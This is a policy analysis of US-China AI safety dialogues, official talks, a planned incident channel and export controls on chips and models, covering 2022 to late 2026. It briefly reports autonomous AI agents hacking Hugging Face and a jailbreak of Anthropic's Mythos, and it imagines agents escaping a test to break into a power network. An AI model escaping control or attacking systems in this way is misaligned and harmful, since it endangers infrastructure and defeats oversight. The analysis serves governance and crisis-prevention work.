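Li sees a gap in the United States between the people who attend these dialogues and the security think tanks that brief Congress. There is also no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's standards work. Even so, Trump's June 2026 order on testing came six weeks after the scientists met and resembles what they asked for in the London statement, except that they wanted a legal duty and the order made early government access voluntary. But officials already had another reason to act, because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed them about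 cyberattacks.

The Singapore contributor lists show the same gap. In 2026 they included people from CAICT, China's state tester, and from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI, the main American testing body. China was therefore discussing evaluation research with America's allies in CAISI's absence.

Chinese participants are closer to power. Concordia AI reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025. A Chinese scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April warned the Shanghai AI conference about self-improving AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who studied CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread across political systems. Meetings like these are one way they could spread, although no binding Chinese rule so far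 sets a limit on dangerous capabilities.

### Who the Chinese participants speak for

Chinese experts' closeness to the state gives them influence, but it also makes it harder for foreign colleagues to know whose views they are hearing. In May 2026, CISS held a seminar on possible US-China cooperation over frontier AI, with guests from CAICT, the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army and other institutions (Tsinghua CISS, *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar*, 2026). The Chinese glossary entry on loss of control quotes the state's AI Safety Governance Framework at length. The American entries rely on Pentagon documents in much the same way, but an American scholar who disagreed with the Pentagon could say so with less risk.

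Prominent Chinese scientists have endorsed stricter rules than official policy requires. Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which calls for legally required testing and delayed release, especially for open-weight models. Chinese regulation exempts the release of model weights from its safety assessment. The Chinese government evidently tolerates such signatures but has not adopted the proposal.

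The bigger weakness for safety evaluation is that the main Chinese developers are mostly absent. In Singapore in 2025, the contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but nobody from a Chinese company that builds frontier models. In 2026, employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei took part. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still missing, though foreign institutes have tested their models more closely than most. An Alibaba researcher who contributes in a personal capacity also can't promise anyone access to Qwen.

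The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu may be open to an invitation. Xiao wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 2026 that both had recently stressed safety evaluation in public. American export restrictions needn't keep them away from a conference. Huawei, which is on the Entity List, contributed to a research agenda in 2026, and a researcher from BAAI, which is also on the list, contributed to one in 2025. This is only modest evidence against the claim that chip controls make Chinese organisations unwilling to cooperate, because contributing to a research agenda requires far less of a company than opening an unreleased model to foreign testers.

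## Talks between the US and Chinese governments

The American and Chinese governments held their first official (Track 1) talks on AI in May 2024 and did not hold another round until September 2026. The two presidents have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments have not announced a joint test of a model, a shared threshold for dangerous capabilities or any access for each other's testers.

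### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own official summary, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including the chip controls. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, which the United States did not endorse. Despite its objections to the chip controls, China attended this first meeting, and both sides signalled afterwards that they wanted to continue.

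Analysts disagree about how much technical expertise the delegations had. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society thinks neither delegation had the expertise to discuss frontier models in depth. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, not on testing models, so the American team was probably more technical than the Chinese one but not equipped to compare evaluations.

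*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, an American national laboratory, calls the results of these talks modest. The main result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It has no bearing on how companies test commercial models.

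The Geneva channel lapsed when President Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames the channel's staffing, which relied on diplomats and White House officials rather than agencies with expertise in frontier models and authority over them. A person involved in the handover told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that they had urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue but found its view of AI "far more laissez-faire" and its interest slight. The new team's slight interest is the more convincing explanation, because a permanent agency might have kept up some technical contact but couldn't have held official talks that the White House didn't want.

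### Beijing announces a dialogue

The Trump administration changed its mind because of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing led officials to quietly discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May 2026.

On 19 May, after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit doesn't mention AI, though it covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment.

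The US side confirmed the talks only in television interviews, which Geopolitechs quotes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Trump confirmed that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but said it was hard to agree on any "when we are competing with each other".

Bessent's aim is easier to meet with closed American models than with most Chinese ones, which anyone can download. China could meet it only by stopping its developers from releasing weights, which would also end CAISI's free access to those weights.

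Expectations for the first round were low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the analyst Paul Triolo said he thought the negotiators would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The statements both governments issued in September do not define that term.

### The New York talks

Two events sharpened the debate before the negotiators met. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which gave the two governments a common danger to discuss. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs without permission. China called the accusation groundless, and the dispute gave each government a reason to doubt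 the other's motives. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes both events as background to the talks.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting was not part of that mechanism. The newspaper's account of the ministry's briefing mentions tariffs and the new trade and investment bodies but not an incident notification system.

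Holding safety talks alongside trade talks has benefits, because Bessent and He have the confidence of their presidents and meet regularly, unlike the Geneva delegations. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI dialogue too.

### "Super intelligence" in Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published accounts of the visit on the 26th, Beijing time. The American account, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also includes the dialogue and the channel, but uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and puts the next round "in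 November".

The White House said both leaders had agreed to adopt the new term, "superintelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". China's own statement didn't use it. The difference doesn't matter as long as officials treat the terms as synonyms, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An agreement that used the word in that sense would not cover any model that CAISI and CAICT have tested so far.

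The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side's announcement of the AI dialogue mentioned testing models. Three days later, China's foreign ministry repeated that it was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

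### Whether the November round took place

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest official reference to safety evaluation in the series of talks. Two days later, a China Daily editorial supported dialogue but accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

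Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

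The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China confirms it, the agreement would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. Xi's general remark about human control fits Bessent's account, but the Chinese readout doesn't record an agreement on military AI.

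The two governments do not appear to have publicly announced a November round separate from the summit. The September texts allowed for several arrangements. Yonhap took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting, while Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On 24 November, after the summit had ended, Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials may have talked privately alongside the summit, or the presidents' conversation may have served as the round.

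By early December, neither government had published any result on pre-release testing, such as a shared list of capabilities to test for, a comparison of methods or the names of a pair of testing bodies. Abiri's essay proposes what developers must do before releasing a system as the next subject to discuss, which suggests that Abiri, an outsider to the talks, didn't think the summit had dealt with it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

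### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, but using it would take several steps. Suppose an American developer's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. The developer first has to notice and tell the US government. American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, reach a Chinese office that is ready to answer, and explain what happened and why it wasn't an attack by the US government. Chinese officials need some way to check that explanation before they decide how to react. Finally, both sides have to stop the agents and repair the damage.

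| Part of the channel | What the governments need to settle | Public position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Which office answers at any hour, and with what authority | No office named |
| Threshold | Which incidents to report, and who decides | Examples from Bessent, but no agreed list |
| Content of an alert | What facts to send, and how quickly | Bessent wants prompt warnings, but there is no agreed form |
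| Verification | How the recipient can check the sender's account | No public provision |
| Response | What each side does, or refrains from doing, after an alert | No public provision |

In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. These gaps remained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

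Choosing contacts takes care, because direct lines between the two countries have failed before. Lim and Kok recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. A line is of little use if the person who answers has to wait for permission to speak. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency, and regular drills would be one way to form it.

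The threshold for alerts is more contentious. Bessent wants a common understanding of the main dangers and has mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace. A commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), asks who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security, and expects China to resist any definition that Washington sets alone. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, wasn't an attack on a government, so a rule limited to threats to national security might not have covered it. But Chinese developers distribute their models through that site, and if the agents had tampered with those files, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly. A threshold low enough to include every such case could produce so many alerts that officials stop paying attention.

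A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and the developer, which will usually have the first evidence, may fear lawsuits or embarrassment. Lim and Kok note that the plan doesn't involve private companies. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, not its agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Holding managers responsible afterwards may make them more careful, but it doesn't ensure that they call the government in time. China's 2025 guide to AI emergencies doesn't mention loss of control, so a runaway agent might not fit its categories. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, calls the channel a confidence-building measure within easy reach, but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively.

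Verification is the part most closely connected to safety evaluation, and probably the hardest. A state that had carried out a cyberattack could blame a runaway model, so it might be hard at first to tell an honest explanation from a cover story. Records of the agents' actions would help, and so would reproducing the incident under controlled conditions. But Chinese testers couldn't reproduce an incident involving a closed American model without the developer's help. The two governments could agree in advance on a minimum set of evidence, such as times, affected systems and the instructions the agents received, with anything useful to attackers removed.

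Waiting may be the most valuable response to an alert. Each side could promise to acknowledge the message within, for example, an hour, and not to retaliate while it checks the facts, provided the sender is visibly shutting the agents down. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. That is a reasonable argument for starting with the channel. However, it would be used only after something had gone wrong, and it wouldn't give either country's testers a model to examine beforehand.

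### Testers without authority, officials without testers

Asia Society explains the slow progress without assuming ill will. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can make decisions about them.

On the American side, CAISI has the testers but can't control a model's release. It is also politically weak, as was clear in April 2026 when the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Bessent has the president's authority to lead the talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury hasn't traditionally dealt with AI. The National Security Agency has influence and technical skill, but an intelligence agency that breaks codes and conducts electronic surveillance is an awkward choice to compare methods with Chinese officials.

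Responsibilities are similarly divided in China. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models, but they don't set national-security policy. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other ministries. He Lifeng handles trade with the United States, while a different vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy. The internet regulator answers to a Communist Party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role. Any promise He Lifeng made to Bessent about testing Chinese models would therefore need the support of several powerful people who weren't part of their talks.

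The gap could spoil an agreement in two ways. Bessent and He could promise that developers will test models before release, but have no one in the talks who knows what the tests should measure. Or CAISI and CAICT could agree that a model is dangerous but have no power to delay its release. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to set up a more durable arrangement, with a technical channel between expert bodies, political supervision and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests nuclear and biological misuse as a promising early topic, because neither country wants third parties to gain such weapons. It considers cyber operations more sensitive, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

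### Is mistrust the bigger obstacle?

Many observers blame mistrust, a more familiar explanation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust, and that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Trump's remarks about guardrails support Chen's view. Asia Society accepts that mistrust remains fundamental, but argues that weak institutions may be the more immediate limit.

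The best evidence for this explanation is what the two presidents have and haven't agreed on. They have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and, if Bessent is right, of major military operations. They have also agreed in principle to a channel for incidents. None of this required anyone to evaluate a model. Pre-release testing does, and they have published nothing on it. But mistrust would produce the same pattern, because a suspicious government risks little by agreeing to a general principle, while a joint test might reveal its methods or weaknesses.

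Testers evidently don't need regulatory authority to compare results when their governments want them to. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together, although CAISI had no power over its release, and the network of safety institutes had already run joint exercises without such authority. CAISI lacks the permission and confidence it would need to work with CAICT, and a reorganisation in Washington wouldn't supply either. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers even at international meetings that both attended. Officials could reverse that choice without a new agency.

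Mistrust also affects how each side interprets the other's actions. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington can easily take this as an attempt to obtain American technology. When American developers work closely with their own government, Beijing may conclude that they have become part of the national-security state. Both suspicions would remain even if the agencies were better staffed.

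Mistrust therefore better explains the absence of joint tests, while the gap between expertise and authority is more likely to matter once tests begin and somebody has to act on a bad result. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, which would mean starting before either problem is solved. The presidents could try this with little effort in Miami by naming one testing body on each side and asking both to test the same downloadable model. The obstacle would be institutional if the testers received permission but couldn't agree whose results counted, and political if they never received permission.

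## Chip controls and cooperation compared date by date

If chip controls make Chinese participants less willing to cooperate on AI safety, they should pull back after the US tightens a control and return after it eases one. Between October 2022 and November 2026, the US government took at least ten steps to restrict access to chips or models and four to ease it. None of the ten led to a known Chinese withdrawal from an AI safety meeting or test, but there was almost no joint testing to withdraw from, which weakens this evidence.

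### Four years of measures

The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered high-performance chips and the machinery for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened them a year later, and the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added more chip-making equipment. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an average of 50 Chinese additions a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

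Accounts of the same measure can give dates several days apart because the department announces, files, publishes and enforces a rule at different times. Its press release on the November 2026 rule is dated 15 November, but it filed the rule on the 16th and the rule took effect on the 19th. Where a few days make no difference, the table gives only the month.

| Date | US measure | Change | What followed on the Chinese side | Participation |
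|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Tighter | Brookings-Tsinghua talks continued; IDAIS began a year later | No change, then new engagement |
| October 2023 | Wider chip rule | Tighter | China signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to official AI talks | New engagement |
| December 2024 | More controls on chip-making equipment | Tighter | Ban on some mineral exports to the US; CnAISDA opened in February | Trade retaliation, new engagement |
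| January 2025 | Entity List entry for Zhipu | Tighter | Zhipu objected but kept publishing weights | Protest |
| March 2025 | Entity List entry for BAAI | Tighter | BAAI objected; one of its researchers joined Singapore's research agenda | Protest |
| April 2025 | Block on Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter | Chinese scientists helped write the Singapore Consensus | No change |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Looser | CnAISDA's text promised international cooperation | New engagement, in words |
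| September 2025 | Entity List extended to affiliates | Tighter | New controls on rare earths | Trade retaliation |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended | Looser | China suspended its new rare-earth rules | No known change |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser | Few orders for the chip | No known change |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter | Official AI talks went ahead in September | New engagement |
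| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, then its withdrawal | Tighter, then looser | Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open alternative | No known change |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Tighter | Two ministries protested; Xi met Trump three days later | Protest, talks continued |

The claim that chip controls reduce cooperation is hardest to reconcile with the autumn of 2023. The wider chip rule appeared in the Federal Register a week before the Bletchley summit, but China still attended, signed the declaration and agreed later that month to start talks with Washington. Beijing retaliated for the December 2024 rule by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not target AI meetings.

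Singapore's research agendas allow a rough comparison between organisations on the Entity List and those off it. Huawei and BAAI contributed despite being listed, and BAAI's researcher did so only a month after the institute's listing. Zhipu, which was also listed, did not contribute, but neither did DeepSeek or Moonshot, which were not on the list at the time. If being listed made an organisation unwilling to talk to foreigners, one would expect a clearer difference between the two groups.

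The events of July 2025 best support the claim. Nvidia confirmed in mid-July that it expected licences for the H20, and CnAISDA promised international cooperation later that month. But the promise was for an annual conference in Shanghai, and CnAISDA had opened in February, one month after Zhipu's listing. The organisers were moving towards international contact before the controls eased.

Controls eased for a longer period after the trade truce of October 2025. According to CSIS, Washington effectively paused any export-control action that might affect China. During the pause, no Chinese developer is known to have offered a foreign government early access to a model. The presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI, but alarm over Mythos had given them a reason to do so apart from the easing.

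### What an Entity List entry does to a lab

An Entity List entry restricts what others may send to a Chinese lab, but it doesn't bar the lab from taking part in a test. If Singapore invited Zhipu to an exercise with American and British testers, Zhipu's staff could attend the meetings and discuss public research. They could also use public benchmarks and open-source tools such as the British institute's Inspect, because American export rules generally don't cover published material.

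Unpublished material could require a licence, including private test tools and the technical details of how an attack got past a model's safeguards. Showing such material to Zhipu's engineers during a visit counts as sending it. A server for confidential tests would also need a licence, and American software stays under American rules when a tester in London or Singapore passes it on. Officials start by presuming they will refuse a licence for either Zhipu or BAAI.

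Even a successful application could come too late. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56% said licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third said more than 300. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October. A tester who applied for a licence to work on K3 when it came out would probably still have been waiting when its successor was released.

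Since 2022, an exception in the rules has allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with listed organisations, without a licence, while writing technical standards. The exception might cover a group drafting a common method for measuring refusals, but it probably wouldn't cover exchanging the results of private attacks on an unreleased model.

The September 2025 affiliates rule would have made partners much harder to find, because it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, estimates that this raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from just over 1,100 to many thousands. An evaluator would have had to investigate a laboratory's owners before sharing a private tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November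 2026.

These legal effects complicate the comparison of dates. If joint work with a listed lab fell after its listing, the cause could be cautious lawyers on the American side, even if the lab was as willing to cooperate as before. Measuring Chinese resentment would require knowing which side had turned down the other.

### The rule before the Shenzhen summit

The November 2026 rule was aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Many use data centres in Southeast Asia, and earlier controls on shipments to China didn't prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

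That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips, but a tester needs far fewer to run a finished model. The rule would therefore hurt Moonshot's training much more than it would hurt an evaluation by CAICT, as long as CAICT rented from a data centre without large Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

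In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented computing power. That month a House committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. Neither vote visibly affected Chinese participation, and China endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February.

China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Yet on 18 November Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November,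 the day Xi met Trump.

Beijing may still care about the controls despite this restraint. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within the administration and want to keep Trump on their side. China could also apply pressure through its mineral export ban, whose suspension was due to expire later in November. On this view, Chinese officials kept talking about AI because they wanted fewer controls, which is the opposite of what the resentment theory predicts.

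Washington's timing had domestic causes too. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that worked with Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department was under pressure over chip smuggling, and that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders.

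### Restricting models as well as chips

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first American export control on an AI model. The government issued the order in a letter it did not publish, and the reason for the order is disputed. Tech Policy Press reports that officials acted after another company described a jailbreak of Mythos. A later report, from a single source, said officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to the model and might copy it. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company.

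The government had reversed the order by 1 July. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that the order had done little for security because several other countries have comparable hacking abilities. The order also gave Chinese developers a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines.

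The order shows a weakness in any future joint programme that relies on a closed American model, since a letter from the Commerce Department could end the testers' access overnight. It isn't evidence of how Chinese testers would react to losing special access to Anthropic's models, because they had none. The November rule removed one legal obstacle by deleting an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, but other controls could still stop a company from sending closed weights to China.

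The distillation dispute creates a more practical problem. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested that companies distilling American models on a large scale could be sanctioned or put on the Entity List, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the advisory firm Trivium, thought officials were looking for a legal basis to act against Chinese models that American businesses wanted to use.

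Beijing protested again when the agencies made their formal accusation in September, but it still sent He Lifeng to the AI talks in New York twelve days later.

To a developer, though, safety testing can look like distillation, because both can involve huge numbers of prompts. In one exercise, the network of safety institutes sent a single model more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. If a Chinese institute sent that many to a closed American model and kept the answers, the model's developer would have reason to worry about copying. The developer could reduce that risk by running the prompts itself and returning only the scores, but the institute would then have to trust someone else's account of how the model behaved, even with an independent observer present.

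Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to Chinese AI technology. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights and training data abroad. Schaefer thinks officials are weighing the commercial success of open models against cyber risks and a wish to control valuable technology. Officials could have these concerns without any grievance about chips. Xi publicly supported open-source development that same month, and Zhipu and Moonshot have since released the weights of stronger models.

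The ministry could put model weights on its list of dual-use goods and require a licence for each release, as it does for rare earths. Schaefer guesses that developers could offer a new model online immediately but would have to pass a security assessment before publishing the weights. Foreign testers would then face the same limits as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

Schaefer also points out that the commerce ministry doesn't have the expertise to decide which models are safe, so it would need another body's tests. This might give CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory the power over releases that Chinese testers now lack. Releases could also face long delays, because officials tend to withhold approval when they have no clear standard and fear being blamed for a mistake.

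### What a deliberate withdrawal looks like

In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November. China's foreign ministry publicly attributed the decision to American arms sales to Taiwan, so the cause does not have to be inferred from the dates.

Beijing is therefore willing to give up talks about catastrophic risks to punish an unrelated American policy. It has made no similar announcement about AI after a chip rule, which is some evidence that it treats the two issues differently. However, Taiwan matters more to Beijing than any single export control, and suspending the nuclear talks deprived Washington of something it had wanted for years. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks until 2026, so a boycott before then would have achieved very little.

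A dispute in August 2026 came closer to safety evaluation, because part of China's retaliation fell on companies that test products. China was responding to measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended follow-up factory inspections that Chinese certifiers had delegated to American bodies, and put American compliance-testing companies on a countermeasure list.

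Those companies check ordinary products, not AI models, and the American measures were not chip controls. But the episode shows that Chinese officials are willing to disrupt technical testing even when it is useful. A regular exchange between CAICT and CAISI could become a target in the next trade dispute, especially if American companies or officials valued it.

### Whether cooperation came before easing

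The two countries haven't held a joint test, so none of the four easings followed one. The three easings that concerned chips came between the official AI talks of May 2024 and those of September 2026, a period when the governments had no working AI dialogue. Researchers were still meeting, but no official is known to have cited their work as a reason for relaxing a control.

Trade explains the H20 decision much better. According to CSIS, China agreed in June 2025 to license rare-earth exports, and in exchange the United States agreed to lift its newest controls and allow licensed H20 sales. Cui thinks these were the first negotiations in which Washington responded to Chinese concerns about export controls. Cui also records that Huang met Trump on 10 July and announced the coming licences within days. The rare-earth deal and Nvidia's lobbying probably both contributed, but the dates don't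 show how much each mattered.

The suspension of the affiliates rule was even more plainly a trade, since China suspended its new rare-earth restrictions in return. Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would take a 25% share of sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

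In return for H200 licences, officials set conditions on who gets the chips. According to the Federal Register, exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Every shipment is also checked before it leaves the United States. The conditions don't require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, though officials could have asked for this.

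Easing chip controls may also be a smaller reward than American officials assume. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 to support Chinese chipmakers. Bessent confirmed in November 2026 that orders were few, according to AsiaOne. Cui had noticed the change in the summer of 2025, when Beijing began to put more emphasis on protecting its own chipmakers. If Chinese leaders want companies to use domestic chips anyway, they have less reason to offer access to models in exchange for American chips.

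Several official contacts came shortly before new restrictions. The December 2024 chip rule came less than three weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI dialogue, and on 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), trade specialists at the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that such companies need licences for advanced computing goods wherever they are located. The remote-access rule came eight weeks after the New York talks.

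These meetings probably didn't cause the restrictions, since export rules take months to prepare, but they didn't prevent them either. In November the chairman of the House China committee welcomed the new rule as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Someone with that aim would have little reason to relax the rule even if Chinese models passed a safety test. The dates are evidence against the hope that talks alone ease pressure to deny compute, but they don't show whether joint testing would, because none of the meetings was a shared evaluation venue.

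### How little the dates can prove

New engagement followed several of the tightenings, but some meeting or other would have followed almost any date. From October 2023 to November 2026 there were at least 19 relevant gatherings: five IDAIS sessions, six Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, four AI summits, two official US-China meetings on AI and two Singapore conferences. That is about one every two months, or 1.5 in an average three-month period. If they had fallen at random, the chance of at least one in any given three months would have been

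1 − e^−1.5 ≈ 0.78.

A Chinese delegation attending an event within three months of a chip rule is weak evidence that the rule had no effect. A withdrawal would have been more informative, but the absence of one doesn't settle much. Excluding the November 2026 rule, which is too recent to judge, there were nine tightenings. If each had a one-in-ten chance of leading China to withdraw from AI cooperation, the chance of seeing no withdrawals after all nine would be 0.9^9, or about 39%. Even at one in four, it would be about 8%.

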